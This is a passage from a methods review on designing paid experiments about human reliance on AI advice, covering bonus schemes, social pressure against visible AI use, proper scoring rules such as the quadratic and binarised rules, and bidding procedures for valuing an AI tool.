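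The researchers tested the idea on 180 people recruited through Prolific, with 60 in each of three groups. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "bicycle". For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer, its confidence and any bonus, then chose to accept the answer or classify the photograph themselves. Those who chose to classify it themselves went to a new screen without the AI's answer. The researchers picked ten images on which people and the AI do about equally well, ten on which the AI does better and ten on which people do better. Across all 30, people and the AI would each be right about half the time.

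The baseline group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. In the static-bonus group, a correct answer earned 3 pence, plus another 3 if the participant had chosen to solve. In the dynamic-bonus group, a correct answer also earned 3 pence, and solving added 6 pence, but only on images where the AI's confidence was below 50%. Participants in all three groups could earn at most £1.80 from their answers.

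| | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Chose "accept" | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose "solve", then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Small sums can change how people respond to advice. When the way an answer earned its reward changed by 3 pence, participants went from accepting the AI's answers on half of the images to accepting them on about one in eight. In the dynamic group, participants accepted 10% of the AI's answers when a bonus was available and 45% when it wasn't.

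It is less clear that people stopped using the AI. Under the static bonus, a participant who agreed with the AI could earn 3 pence for a correct answer by pressing "accept", or 6 pence by pressing "solve" and entering the same answer. Holstein and colleagues conclude that participants gamed the bonus this way, and some said so in their comments. One wrote that they would take the extra payment if they were fairly sure and the AI agreed.

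People can match the AI's answer without copying it, though, because anyone who correctly identifies a bear that the AI has also identified will give the same answer. Such matches should be more common when people solve more images themselves, particularly easy ones that they would otherwise have left to the AI. Even in the baseline group, which had no bonus, 17.3% of answers came from people who chose to solve and then agreed with the AI.

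Whatever the reason for the matches, pressing "accept" is a poor measure of reliance here. If the matching answers are shares of all completed images, participants' final answers agreed with the AI about 68% of the time in the baseline group, 58% with the static bonus and 52% with the dynamic one. On that assumption, the static bonus reduced agreement with the AI by about 9 points, while the acceptance rate fell by more than 37 points.

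The results for images on which the AI does better than people also suggest that participants kept using its answers. Acceptance on these images fell from 73% in the baseline group to 30% with the static bonus and 52% with the dynamic one, which Holstein and colleagues call underreliance. But accuracy on the same images rose from 81.4% to 84.1% and 87.1%, when it should have fallen if participants had ignored good advice.

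The static bonus also paid too much for solving. The researchers had assumed that solving takes 20 seconds per image, so that someone who solved everything would finish 15 images and earn about 45 pence, the same as someone who accepted all 30 answers. But participants in this group completed about 27 images in the five minutes while choosing to solve most of them. Solving 27 images and getting half of them right earns about 81 pence, so the participants who solved nearly everything were responding sensibly to the payment.

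The static bonus lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points and the dynamic bonus raised it by 1.0, each about a tenth of a standard deviation. In an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 people, a difference that small would give a t-statistic of about 0.5 and could easily arise by chance. Holstein and colleagues report t-statistics of 5 to 6 because they gave more weight to participants whose results they considered more precise, so the accuracy finding depends on that weighting. The fall in acceptance was more than ten times as large in standard deviations and would be clear with or without the weighting.

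The dynamic bonus helped most where the researchers hoped it would, on images where people outperform the AI. It raised accuracy on these from 49.9% to 57.3%, though the effect is only a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants in this group also reported more mental strain and completed fewer images. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives about 16.3 correct answers per person in the baseline group, 17.0 with the static bonus and 15.4 with the dynamic one, so the dynamic group produced the fewest correct answers despite having the highest accuracy. An employer who loses nothing on an unfinished image might prefer the dynamic bonus, but one who pays for every correct label would prefer the static one.

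### Being seen to use AI

People may also avoid an AI for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In two experiments, David Almog tested whether people use AI less when someone will see how much they used it. In both, participants sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, saw an AI's answer after each choice and could switch to it. Almog told them that the AI was right 85% of the time, which was true of the images they saw.

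The smaller experiment in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) recruited 220 people through Prolific. Participants earned a $5 bonus if their final answer on one randomly chosen image was correct. Everyone had to join a short video call at the end to hear the result. Half also learned in advance that the caller would review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average.

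Participants who expected the review switched answers on 39.5% of images, compared with 44.0% in the other group. Their final accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 80.9%. The two groups' first answers were about equally accurate, so those who expected the review lost accuracy by turning down good advice. Almog estimates that the answers they kept because of the review were right only about a quarter of the time. With a $5 bonus, their lower accuracy meant they gave up about 13.5 cents each on average to avoid looking dependent on AI in front of a stranger.

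Appearances can also affect a person's future income. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers on the online labour market Upwork for $10 each. A personnel specialist would rate them, and the ratings would help decide who was invited back at double the pay. The specialist would see every worker's final accuracy and, for some workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task, again with AI assistance.

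When the specialist could see their AI use, workers switched on 26.2% of images instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good track record made no difference. The workers seem to have worried about looking unsure of themselves. When Almog let them choose a trait to highlight in their public feedback, 25.8% of those who expected the feedback to mention their AI use chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 11.9% of those whose AI use was private.

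To represent this choice, Almog uses a threshold much like the one for effort. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever their own answer is less likely to be right than the AI's. If evaluators penalise AI use, the worker should switch only when the gap is larger than the penalty:

$$\text{switch if}\quad P_H < P_{AI}-\text{penalty}$$

A later stage of the experiment provides an estimate of the penalty. In that stage, some workers rated one another and earned more if they picked accurate colleagues. A colleague's score rose by about 1 point for each percentage point of accuracy and fell by 0.36 points for each percentage point of AI use. With an 85% accurate AI, a worker facing such raters would get the best score by keeping any first answer with more than about a 49% chance of being right, while a worker maximizing accuracy alone would keep only those with more than an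 85% chance.

In both experiments, participants knew the AI's accuracy and had a clear reason to be accurate, so those who rejected its advice underrelied on it by the standard of accuracy. But a worker who wanted to impress an evaluator, and so kept an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, may have made the best choice for their own career. The wish to save effort makes people more likely to accept advice, while fear of looking dependent makes them less likely to. These motives can cancel out or reinforce other influences in ways a reliance rate doesn't show.

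The instructions could account for part of the effect. People who hear that someone will count how often they used the AI may infer that they are supposed to use it less. Almog kept the wording neutral, but the announcement still draws attention to the count. The two experiments also differ in who responded to the review. In the smaller one, only participants from ethnic minorities did, while the larger one showed no such difference.

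Researchers can create the same pressure unintentionally. An interviewer who watches a doctor use a diagnostic system, or asks her to explain each decision aloud, gives her a reason to disagree with the AI occasionally. An anonymous online study of the same system may find more reliance just because its participants don't feel this pressure.

### Why older studies found the opposite

Greiner and colleagues found that incentives increased reliance on an algorithm. Two older studies found that incentives made people do worse with a reliable decision aid. *The effects of financial incentives in experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) describes those two studies in its review of 74 studies that varied how much participants earned for good performance.

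In Arkes, Dawes and Christensen's *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (1986), participants saw the grades of 20 students and predicted which of them had won honours. Some received a simple formula that was right 70% of the time, and were told its accuracy and warned that it was hard to beat. Participants without incentives mostly used the formula and got 66% of their predictions right. Those who earned money for correct predictions tended to abandon it and got 63% right. Ashton (1990), in *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, got the same result with predictions of bond ratings.

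Participants knew the formula's accuracy, so abandoning it was a mistake unless they knew something the formula missed, and their results suggest they didn't. Camerer and Hogarth interpret this as a case of too much effort. People try harder when money is at stake, and when a simple rule already does nearly as well as anyone can, trying harder leads them to replace it with something worse.

Paying people for performance helps on tasks where extra effort improves performance. In one study in the review, participants tried to remember 28 checks that auditors look for in a company. Those who earned money for each one recalled 12.0 on average, compared with 9.8 for those on a flat fee. When they only had to recognise the checks on a list, the averages were 16.3 and 15.8. Across all 74 studies, the most common result was no effect on average performance. Introducing a small payment for performance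 was more likely to have an effect than increasing an existing one. In an experiment on reliance, whether pay depends on the answers may therefore matter more than how large it is.

Incentives can also change what people do without changing how much they say they trust an algorithm. In the Airbnb experiment, participants who received plain AI advice rated its credibility from 0 to 10. Ratings were 0.2 points higher with performance pay and 0.4 points higher with tournament pay, but neither difference was significant at the 5% level. A researcher who measured only trust would probably have concluded that payment doesn't matter.

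One explanation for the conflict is that some tasks made people more inclined to trust their own judgment. Anyone can form an opinion from a student's grades, and a formula that is wrong three times in ten may seem easy to improve on. Fewer people have a firm idea of what an apartment in Vienna costs per night. Incentives might then increase people's trust in whichever source they already believe is better. In the Airbnb experiment, performance pay raised the weight of advice by 0.15 among people who were not overconfident and by 0.08 among those who were, so overconfidence may have weakened the effect but did not reverse it.

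The severity of penalties may also matter. In *Learning From Feedback*, Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991) studied how people learn a repeated decision under lighter or heavier penalties for deviating from the best answer. According to Camerer and Hogarth, incentives combined with stiff penalties led participants to experiment more, which lowered their overall performance. People who lose money each time a formula fails may likewise keep looking for a better method, even if none exists.

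The order of events could also explain the difference. In both studies, incentives moved people away from the easier option, but the order determined which option that was. In the honours study, participants had the formula from the start, so following it saved them the effort of forming their own opinion. Incentives made that effort worthwhile, and people deferred less, as the condition derived by Holstein and colleagues would predict for someone who wrongly believes they can beat the formula. In the Airbnb experiment, everyone had to form an opinion before the advice appeared, so deferring could no longer save that effort. The easiest option was to keep the first estimate, and incentives moved people away from it.

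The timing data only weakly support the effort explanation, because people with incentives spent almost no extra time on their final estimates. A direct test would vary both the payment and when the advice appears. If effort explains the conflict, performance pay should make people defer less when they see the advice from the start, and more when they have to answer first.

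## Scoring rules that reward honest probability reports

Since payment affects how people use advice, researchers need a payment that rewards the behaviour they want to measure. This takes more care when participants report a probability, such as "a 70% chance of delay", than when they choose between two options, because some payments that look fair reward people for exaggerating.

Asking participants for probabilities is worth the extra effort because probabilities carry more information than choices. A participant who turns down a flight shows only that they think the chance of delay is above their threshold. If the AI's advice raises their estimate from 55% to 95% and they would turn down the flight at either value, a researcher who records only choices will see no effect of the advice.

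Researchers can also score one probability under many different error costs. Someone who reports a 40% chance of delay should book if both errors cost the same, but not under the unequal flight payoffs, where the threshold is 36%. Readers who disagree about the costs can each apply their own. The calculated choice may not be the one the person would have made, though, so it helps to collect both, as Agarwal and colleagues did. (A later section describes a study of re-arrest that also collected both kinds of answer.)

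### A rule that fails and two that work

Suppose a researcher pays up to $1 per answer, in proportion to the probability that the participant placed on whatever happened. Someone who reports a 70% chance of delay earns 70 cents if the flight is late and 30 cents if it is on time. If they really believe 70%, this honest report earns 58 cents on average, but a report of 100% would earn 70 cents. For a belief $q$ and a report $r$, the expected payment is:

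$$q\,r+(1-q)(1-r)=(1-q)+(2q-1)\,r$$

This rises with $r$ whenever $q$ is above one half, so participants who think a delay more likely than not should report 100%, and those who think it less likely should report 0%. A researcher who didn't notice this incentive would conclude that the participants were very overconfident.

A scoring rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than one's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. The best-known strictly proper rule is the quadratic rule, or Brier rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It counts the outcome $\theta$ as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and deducts the squared distance between the outcome and the report:

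$$S(r,\theta)=1-(\theta-r)^2$$

A participant with belief $q$ expects to lose $(1-r)^2$ with probability $q$ and $r^2$ with probability $1-q$. Multiplying out the squares and collecting terms gives:

$$1-q(1-r)^2-(1-q)r^2 \;=\; 1-q(1-q)-(r-q)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the report. It is zero when $r=q$ and reduces the score for any other report, so the rule is strictly proper.

The logarithmic rule gives a score of $\ln r$ if the event happens and $\ln(1-r)$ if it doesn't. The expected score is $q\ln r+(1-q)\ln(1-r)$, and its slope is $q/r-(1-q)/(1-r)$. The slope is positive for reports below $q$, zero at $q$ and negative above it, so the honest report is again the only one that maximizes the expected score. The table gives the expected scores for a person who believes the event has a 70% chance of happening.

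| Report | Linear | Quadratic | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.693 |
| 60% | 0.54 | 0.78 | −0.632 |
| 70% | 0.58 | **0.79** | **−0.611** |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.78 | −0.639 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.75 | −0.765 |
| 100% | **0.70** | 0.70 | −∞ |

Scores under the logarithmic rule have no lower limit, because someone who reports 100% and is wrong scores minus infinity. Researchers who want to pay participants by this rule have to cap the loss or forbid extreme reports.

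Both rules also reward people for knowing more. Under the quadratic rule, an honest participant expects to score 0.75 with a belief of 50% and 0.91 with a belief of 90%. Gneiting and Raftery (2004) note that strictly proper rules encourage forecasters to be careful as well as honest.

### Turning a decision into a scoring rule

A researcher who already has a decision task can build a proper rule from it. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* gives the method. The researcher takes the reported probability, finds the action with the highest expected score for that probability, and pays whatever the action earns:

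$$\tilde S(r,\theta)=S\big(a^{*}(r),\theta\big)$$

With the unequal flight payoffs, a reported chance of delay below 36% counts as booking the flight, which earns 0.5 if the flight is on time and −1 if it is late. A report above 36% counts as turning the flight down, which earns −0.5 if it is on time and 0.8 if it is late. Participants cannot expect to earn more by misreporting, because an honest report leads the researcher to make the best choice given their belief. A false report leads to the same choice or a worse one.

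This threshold rule is proper but not strictly proper, because someone who believes 40% can report 99% and lose nothing. Hullman and colleagues generally require researchers to pay and grade participants by the same rule, but they let researchers re-score beliefs under a different rule if they were collected under a proper one. This exception is safe only if the first rule is strictly proper, or if participants report honestly even when a false report would earn them just as much. If researchers paid participants by the flight rule, they could not re-score the answers with a threshold of 50%, because a report of 99% might come from someone who believes 40%.

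### Which error costs a rule rewards

Conversely, under mild technical conditions, every proper rule for a yes/no event is a weighted mixture of threshold rules, as the statistician Mark Schervish showed in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989).

To see how, take a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1 and imagine a decision in which a false alarm costs $t$ and a miss costs $1-t$. The threshold formula gives $t/(t+1-t)=t$, so a person should act as if the answer is "yes" when its probability is above $t$. Let $L_t(r,\theta)$ be the loss from acting on the report $r$ in this decision. It is $1-t$ if the report is below $t$ and the event happens, $t$ if the report is at or above $t$ and the event doesn't happen, and zero otherwise. The total loss under a proper rule, leaving aside anything the report can't affect, is then:

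$$\int_0^1 w(t)\,L_t(r,\theta)\,dt$$

The weight $w(t)$ is never negative and measures how much the decision with threshold $t$ counts. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) cites Schervish's description of a scoring rule as an average over every simple choice between two actions.

The quadratic rule has a weight of 2 at every threshold. If a participant reports $r$ and the event happens, they have missed it in every decision with a threshold above $r$, and the sum of those losses is the squared error:

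$$\int_r^1 2(1-t)\,dt=(1-r)^2$$

The logarithmic rule gives a decision threshold $t$ the weight $1/\big(t(1-t)\big)$, which is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 101 at a threshold of 1%. Decisions in which a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm therefore count about 25 times as heavily as decisions in which the two errors are equally bad. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) reports a simulated betting game in which the total loss across all thresholds, weighted this way, matched the loss under the logarithmic rule to four decimal places.

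A rule is strictly proper if its weight is positive at almost every threshold, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains. The flight rule has all its weight at 36%, so it does not penalise changing a report from 40% to 99%.

Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing how much weight to give each decision threshold. Most of the veterans' hospital radiologists described earlier had thresholds between 11% and 15%, a range that receives only 4% of the total weight under the quadratic rule. A researcher who used that rule to choose a display for them could pick the wrong one. Suppose half of the patients have a 10% chance of pneumonia and the other half have a 60% chance. Doctors report 10% for the first group and 80% for the second with display A, and 20% and 60% with display B.

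Display B scores better under the quadratic rule, with an average loss from misjudged probabilities of 0.005, compared with 0.02 for display A. But a doctor with a threshold of 13% makes the right choice for every patient with display A, because 60% and the overstated 80% are both above the threshold. With display B, the same doctor diagnoses pneumonia in all the patients with a 10% chance of it, because the display overstates that chance as 20%.

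Flores and colleagues think the logarithmic rule covers too broad a range of situations to be useful in a clinic. They fix how harmful one type of error is relative to the other, and average the score over a range of disease prevalence that clinical experts choose.

### Why small errors cost so little

Under the quadratic rule, a report that is off by 0.1 loses only 0.01 on average, or 1 cent when the maximum payment is $1. The loss is small because someone who believes 70% and reports 80% changes only the decisions in the mixture with thresholds between 70% and 80%, and the two actions in those decisions are almost equally good for that person. Participants whose reports are already close to the truth therefore have little financial reason to think harder or move a slider.

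Economists have worked out which proper scoring rule gives people the strongest reason to study the information when payments must stay within fixed limits. For a yes/no state, it is a threshold rule with its threshold at the prior, so the participant in effect bets on whether the information has made the event more or less likely.

For example, suppose half of all flights are late, the AI is right 80% of the time and an answer can earn up to $1. Under the quadratic rule, a participant who ignores the AI and reports 50% earns 75 cents on average, while one who follows it and reports 80% or 20% earns 84 cents, a gain of 9 cents. If the researcher instead pays $1 for a report on the correct side of 50% and nothing for one on the wrong side, using the AI raises the average payment by 30 cents, from 50 to 80 cents.

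This stronger incentive rewards people for using the AI but not for reporting an exact probability, since a report of 51% earns as much as one of 80%. Mixing in a little of the quadratic rule makes the rule strictly proper. But in a mixture of nine parts threshold rule to one part quadratic rule, a 10-point error that doesn't cross 50% costs only a tenth of a cent. When the maximum payment is fixed, putting more weight on one threshold leaves less for the others. An optimised rule is therefore useful in a study of whether people use the AI's advice at all, but less so in one that needs accurate probabilities for re-scoring.

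### Risk aversion and payment in chances

The derivations so far assume that participants maximise their average payment. People who dislike risk may prefer a smaller, safer amount. Under the quadratic rule with a $1 maximum, a report of 50% always pays 75 cents. Someone who values money by its square root, a common way to model dislike of risk, does best by reporting about 65% when they believe 70%, and about 83% when they believe 90%. A researcher who takes these reports at face value will underestimate how certain the person is.

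In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, Hossain and Okui (2013) solve this by paying participants in chances of winning a prize. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the participant wins a fixed prize if the squared error of their report is smaller than that number. Someone who reports 70% has a squared error of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so their chance of winning is 91% or 51%. If they believe the event has a 70% chance of happening, their overall chance of winning is 79%, and any other report would lower it.

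Under the binarised rule, a participant either wins the prize or doesn't, so anyone who wants the prize should want the highest chance of winning it, however much they dislike risk. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) compared the binarised rule with the quadratic rule in separate groups of participants and found that reports were less accurate under the quadratic rule.

### What happens when participants see the odds

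A rule that works in theory can still mislead the people who use it. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarised rule on undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. The students learned the chance that a computer would select a red urn rather than a blue one, for example 3 in 10. They then had to report how likely the red urn was, so the honest answer was the number they had just read.

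Each participant answered this question in ten rounds, and updated their answers after seeing balls drawn from the selected urn. Participants could win $8 for a good answer. The researchers told everyone that an accurate report would give them the best chance of the prize, but varied what else they explained. Each group had about 60 people.

| What participants learned about the payment | False reports | False reports when the true chance was not 50% |
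|---|---|---|
| The chances of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A verbal description of the procedure | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that accurate reports give the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% |

People who saw the exact odds gave nearly twice as many false reports as people who saw none. The false reports differed from the true chance by 17 percentage points on average, and those of people who saw the odds tended to be closer to 50%. Another group started without the odds but saw their own chance of winning after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

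The odds may explain why. If the chance of red is 80%, an honest report wins with a probability of 96% if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. A report of 70% changes these figures to 91% and 51%. This can look better because it gains 15 points if the urn is blue and loses only 5 if it is red, but red is four times as likely, so the overall chance of winning falls from 84% to 83%. Some participants wrote that they chose 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize. When the chance of red was 80%, this choice lowered their chance of winning by 9 percentage points.

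Danz and colleagues also gave 162 people the same pairs of odds without mentioning beliefs, and asked them to pick the pair they preferred. Most did not pick the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When the chance of red was 20%, about half chose a pair closer to the safe middle. So the incentives themselves led participants away from the best answer, and they did not misreport just because they misunderstood a question about beliefs.

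The quadratic rule had a similar problem. When the true chance was not 50%, people who saw its payments gave false reports 39.2% of the time, compared with 25.6% for those who did not. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* separately reanalysed the original data on the binarised rule and confirmed the pull towards the centre.

This bias can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition and asked participants how likely they were to have come first in a group of four. When participants were not given the odds, men put their chances about 15 percentage points higher than women did, after allowing for performance. When they were given the odds, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

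In a reliance study, the same bias could look like distrust of the AI. A participant who correctly believes that the AI's warning means an 80% chance of delay, but reports 65% to be safe, appears to have given the advice too little weight. If the researcher scores answers with a threshold of 50%, a pull towards the centre does no harm because the report stays on the same side of the threshold. But at the radiologists' threshold of 13%, a participant who believes the probability is 10% and reports 20% is scored as making an unnecessary diagnosis. Re-scoring is therefore least reliable when one kind of error is much worse than the other.

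### How much to tell participants

One remedy is to withhold the odds and tell participants only that honest reports give them the best chance of winning. Danz and colleagues found that this produced the most accurate reports, but they call it a "somewhat perverse option". Economists pay participants to motivate them, yet here the payment works best when participants don't know its details.

The verbal description is a compromise. Participants learn that the computer will draw two random numbers between 0 and 1. If the event happens, they win if their report is above the smaller number. If it doesn't happen, they win if their report is below the larger one. This procedure is mathematically the same as the binarised rule, so participants can check the claim about honesty. The description led to about as few false reports as giving no explanation, though Danz and colleagues doubt that participants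 understood the incentives.

Withholding the odds does not strictly break the requirement that participants know the scoring rule, because a rational person needs to know only enough to identify the best response. Telling participants that honest reports give the best chance is enough, provided that it is true and they believe it. However, they can't judge how much effort an answer deserves, because they don't know how much they lose by being careless. Few seem to mind, as only one of the 60 people who received no explanation asked to see the details afterwards.

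Other economists question whether researchers should pay for beliefs at all. Healy's (2025) lecture slides, *ExpEcon Methods*, list evidence on both sides. Several studies found that paid reports were more accurate or less noisy, and unpaid participants may fall back on round answers such as 50% or 100%. In one of these studies, payment reduced errors only among people with a basic grasp of Bayes' rule. Other studies found no benefit, and a complicated payment scheme can weaken people's ordinary wish to tell the truth. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes an online study in which Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the binarised rule and another incentive-compatible method with a simple unpaid question. The more complicated methods did not always produce better data.

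Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precision. If theory predicts that people will act differently once they think an event is more than 30% likely, the researcher can ask whether their belief is above 30% and make the truthful answer clearly more profitable. In a reliance study with one agreed threshold, this would give the researcher enough to grade decisions, but not to re-score the answers under other payoffs.

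### Judging ages with an AI's advice

*Learning from an Unknown DGP*, the 160-round experiment from July 2026, applied these lessons to AI advice. Its 377 participants looked at photographs of faces and reported the probability that each person was over 21. They then received a prediction from an "AI Assistant" that the person was more likely over 21 or more likely under 21, and could change their report. Half of the people in the photographs were over 21, but the instructions omitted this.

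The researchers used the binarised rule to award a $6 bonus. In the one round that counted, either the first or the second report determined the chance of winning. Because of the findings by Danz and colleagues, the researchers told participants only that truthful reports would give them the best chance of the bonus. Participants could learn the details at the end.

About half of the participants received no information about the AI. The others learned that it was right about 76% of the time. With every recommendation, they also saw that the AI correctly identified about 83% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21. A careful participant could have worked out from these three figures that roughly half of the people were over 21.

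If a report above 50% counts as "over 21", the first reports were correct 61.8% of the time and the second reports 66.2%. The AI was right on 76.3% of the same judgements. But the median participant's first reports had an average squared error of 0.267, while reporting 50% for every face would have given 0.25. So at least half of the participants would have had a better chance of the bonus on their first reports by answering 50% every time. Most people could tell older faces from younger ones a little better than chance, but they were too sure of their answers.

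Participants left their report unchanged 78.6% of the time. When they responded to the advice, the size of the change depended heavily on their first report. The last column of the table shows the report that Bayes' rule would give if the first report were accurate and the AI's errors were unrelated to the participant's.

| First report (chance of being over 21) | AI's advice | Average change | Change by Bayes' rule |
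|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | Over 21 | up 29 points | up 4 points |
| 40–50% | Over 21 | up 8 points | up 24 points |
| 50–60% | Under 21 | down 8 points | down 32 points |
| 90% or more | Under 21 | down 20 points | down 7 points |

By this standard, people moved too far when they had been nearly certain and not far enough when they had been unsure. Yes/no answers alone would have shown little of the first pattern, because a participant who goes from 3% to 32% still answers "under 21".

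The large changes may have been sensible, though, because people who had been too confident in their first report had good reason to become less confident when the AI disagreed. The small changes near the middle are harder to defend, unless the AI was also much less accurate on the faces participants found difficult.

The researchers found that a simple rule described average reports better than an adjusted version of Bayes' rule. Under this rule, people already on the AI's side of 50% keep their report, and people on the other side move theirs a little over halfway to 50%. The rule can't explain why accuracy improved, because someone who follows it never crosses 50% and so never changes their yes/no answer. A rule that fits average probabilities well may therefore predict decisions badly.

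People updated in similar ways and were about equally accurate whether or not they had the information about the AI. The information also hardly changed their beliefs about the AI's overall accuracy, which the two groups estimated at 68.2% and 67.0% on average. The experiment therefore can't show how people would respond if they fully accepted the stated accuracy.

The weak incentive may explain some of the unchanged reports. Suppose a participant starts at 45%, the AI's advice is "over 21", and Bayes' rule gives 69%. Leaving the report at 45% lowers the chance of winning the $6 bonus by about 6 percentage points, an expected loss of 35 cents. But each report had only a 1 in 320 chance of determining the bonus, so ignoring the advice cost about a tenth of a cent on average. Some participants may have trusted the AI but not bothered to move the slider.

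## Paying participants so that relying well pays best

Proper scoring rules pay people to report what they believe. Reliance, though, is usually a choice, such as whether to follow the AI's answer or use the tool at all. Researchers can pay for that choice directly, as long as the choice that earns the most is also the one they will count as correct.

### One rule for payment and analysis

Hullman and colleagues require researchers to use the same rule to pay participants for their choices and to grade those choices. If the rules differ, a choice that is sensible under the payment rule can look biased under the grading rule.

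Suppose participants screen patients with an AI's help and earn 10 cents for each correct answer. The AI gives 20 of the patients a 30% chance of disease each. Participants know that its percentages are accurate, and 6 of the 20 are ill. When the researchers later analyse the answers, they count a miss four times as much as a false alarm, because misses do more harm in a real clinic.

| Answer for all 20 patients | Earnings | Loss in the analysis |
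|---|---|---|
| "Healthy" | $1.40 | 6 misses × 4 = 24 |
| "Ill" | $0.60 | 14 false alarms × 1 = 14 |

A participant who wants to earn as much as possible answers "healthy" every time. The researchers then conclude that this person gave the AI's warnings too little weight, although following them would have cost the participant 80 cents. The researchers could avoid the problem by deducting 4 cents for each miss and 1 cent for each false alarm from a starting sum. Or they could keep paying for accuracy and analyse accuracy.

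Kaur and colleagues considered rewarding good reliance directly in a trip-planning study that paid 20 pence per correct answer. They decided against it because the study was meant to measure how people rely on AI without encouragement. One option was a larger bonus for correct answers when the AI was wrong. Another was a bonus only when the final answer was correct and the first answer had disagreed with the AI.

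Both bonuses can also reward bad decisions. Suppose a task has two possible answers and the AI is right 80% of the time. With the first bonus, if a correct answer earns 10 cents when the AI is right and 50 cents when it is wrong, a participant with no other information earns an average of 8 cents by following the AI and 10 cents by contradicting it. The second bonus can make it profitable to lie in the first answer. If a participant is 70% sure of answer A and their errors are unrelated to the AI's, they have a 24% chance of the bonus by starting with A and a 56% chance by starting with B and switching to A whenever the AI recommends it.

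### Bidding for the use of an AI

Economists have a standard way to find out what something is worth to a person, called the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method after the three researchers who published it in 1964. Applied to an AI tool, it has three steps:

1. The participant enters a bid, which is the most they would pay to use the AI on a task.
2. The computer draws a price at random.
3. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the participant pays the price and uses the AI. If the bid is lower, they pay nothing and don't use it.

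The participant pays the price, not the bid, so the bid affects only whether they buy. Suppose a successful result earns 50 cents and the participant thinks the AI has a 60% chance of success. One use is then worth 30 cents to them on average, and they do best to bid exactly that. Bidding 40 cents makes a difference only when the price is between 30 and 40, and then they pay, say, 36 cents for something worth 30. Bidding 20 cents makes a difference only when the price is between 20 and 30, and then they miss the chance to buy for, say, 24 cents.

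If every price from 0 to 50 cents is equally likely, a participant who values one use at $v$ cents and bids $b$ can expect to gain, in cents:

$$\frac{1}{50}\int_0^b (v-p)\,dp=\frac{v^2-(b-v)^2}{100}$$

That is 9 cents for the honest bid of 30, and 8 cents for a bid of 20 or 40. The penalty grows with the square of the error, as under the quadratic rule, so a bid in this setting is effectively a probability report. Bidding also shares the quadratic rule's weakness that small errors cost very little.

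The AI's value also depends on what happens without it. If the participant could try the task alone and had a 40% chance of earning the 50 cents, the AI would add only 20 percentage points, worth 10 cents. Researchers therefore have to tell participants what happens if they don't buy.

### Bids after seeing the AI make mistakes

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 577 US adults. Participants first watched ten demonstrations of an AI tool that draws diagrams from text prompts. They earned 10 cents each time they correctly predicted whether it would succeed. The tool failed in one, three or five of the demonstrations, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones.

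Participants then saw a summary of the tool's results and sketches of eight new diagrams. For each one, they bid for the chance to write a prompt and earn 50 cents if the tool produced the right diagram. Everyone had the same sum to bid with, and nobody saw the results of their prompts until the end. The table compares the average bids with what one use would be worth if the tool succeeded as often as it did in the demonstrations.

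| Failures in ten demonstrations | Value at the demonstrated rate | Mean bid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 | $0.18 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 | $0.11 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 | $0.04 |

Seeing more failures caused people to bid less. This effect can be called causal because the researchers assigned the number of failures at random. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

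The bids were well below the values in the second column, but that doesn't show that people underrelied on the tool. Participants had to write their own prompts, and may have doubted that they could do it as well as whoever wrote the ones in the demonstrations. Writing a prompt also takes effort, so a person who would want 10 cents for the trouble should bid 10 cents less. Some people may have bid less because they dislike risking money on an uncertain result. The new diagrams could also be harder or easier for the tool than the earlier ones, especially since its failures had depended on complexity.

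Effort and dislike of risk don't explain the pattern well by themselves. The effort of writing a prompt should lower all bids by about the same amount, but the difference shrinks from 18 cents to 4. Dislike of risk should matter most when success and failure are equally likely, but bids came closest to the demonstrated value in that case.

Prior experience would fit the bids better. A participant might have succeeded in 9 of 23 earlier attempts with similar tools and added the ten demonstrations to that record. If one demonstration failed, they would expect success in 18 of 33 cases, which makes one use worth 27 cents. With three and five failures, it would be worth 24 and 21 cents. These values match the average bids, but 9 and 23 were chosen to produce that match, and nobody measured participants' experience. The calculation shows that a sensible person with modest expectations could have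 bid this way.
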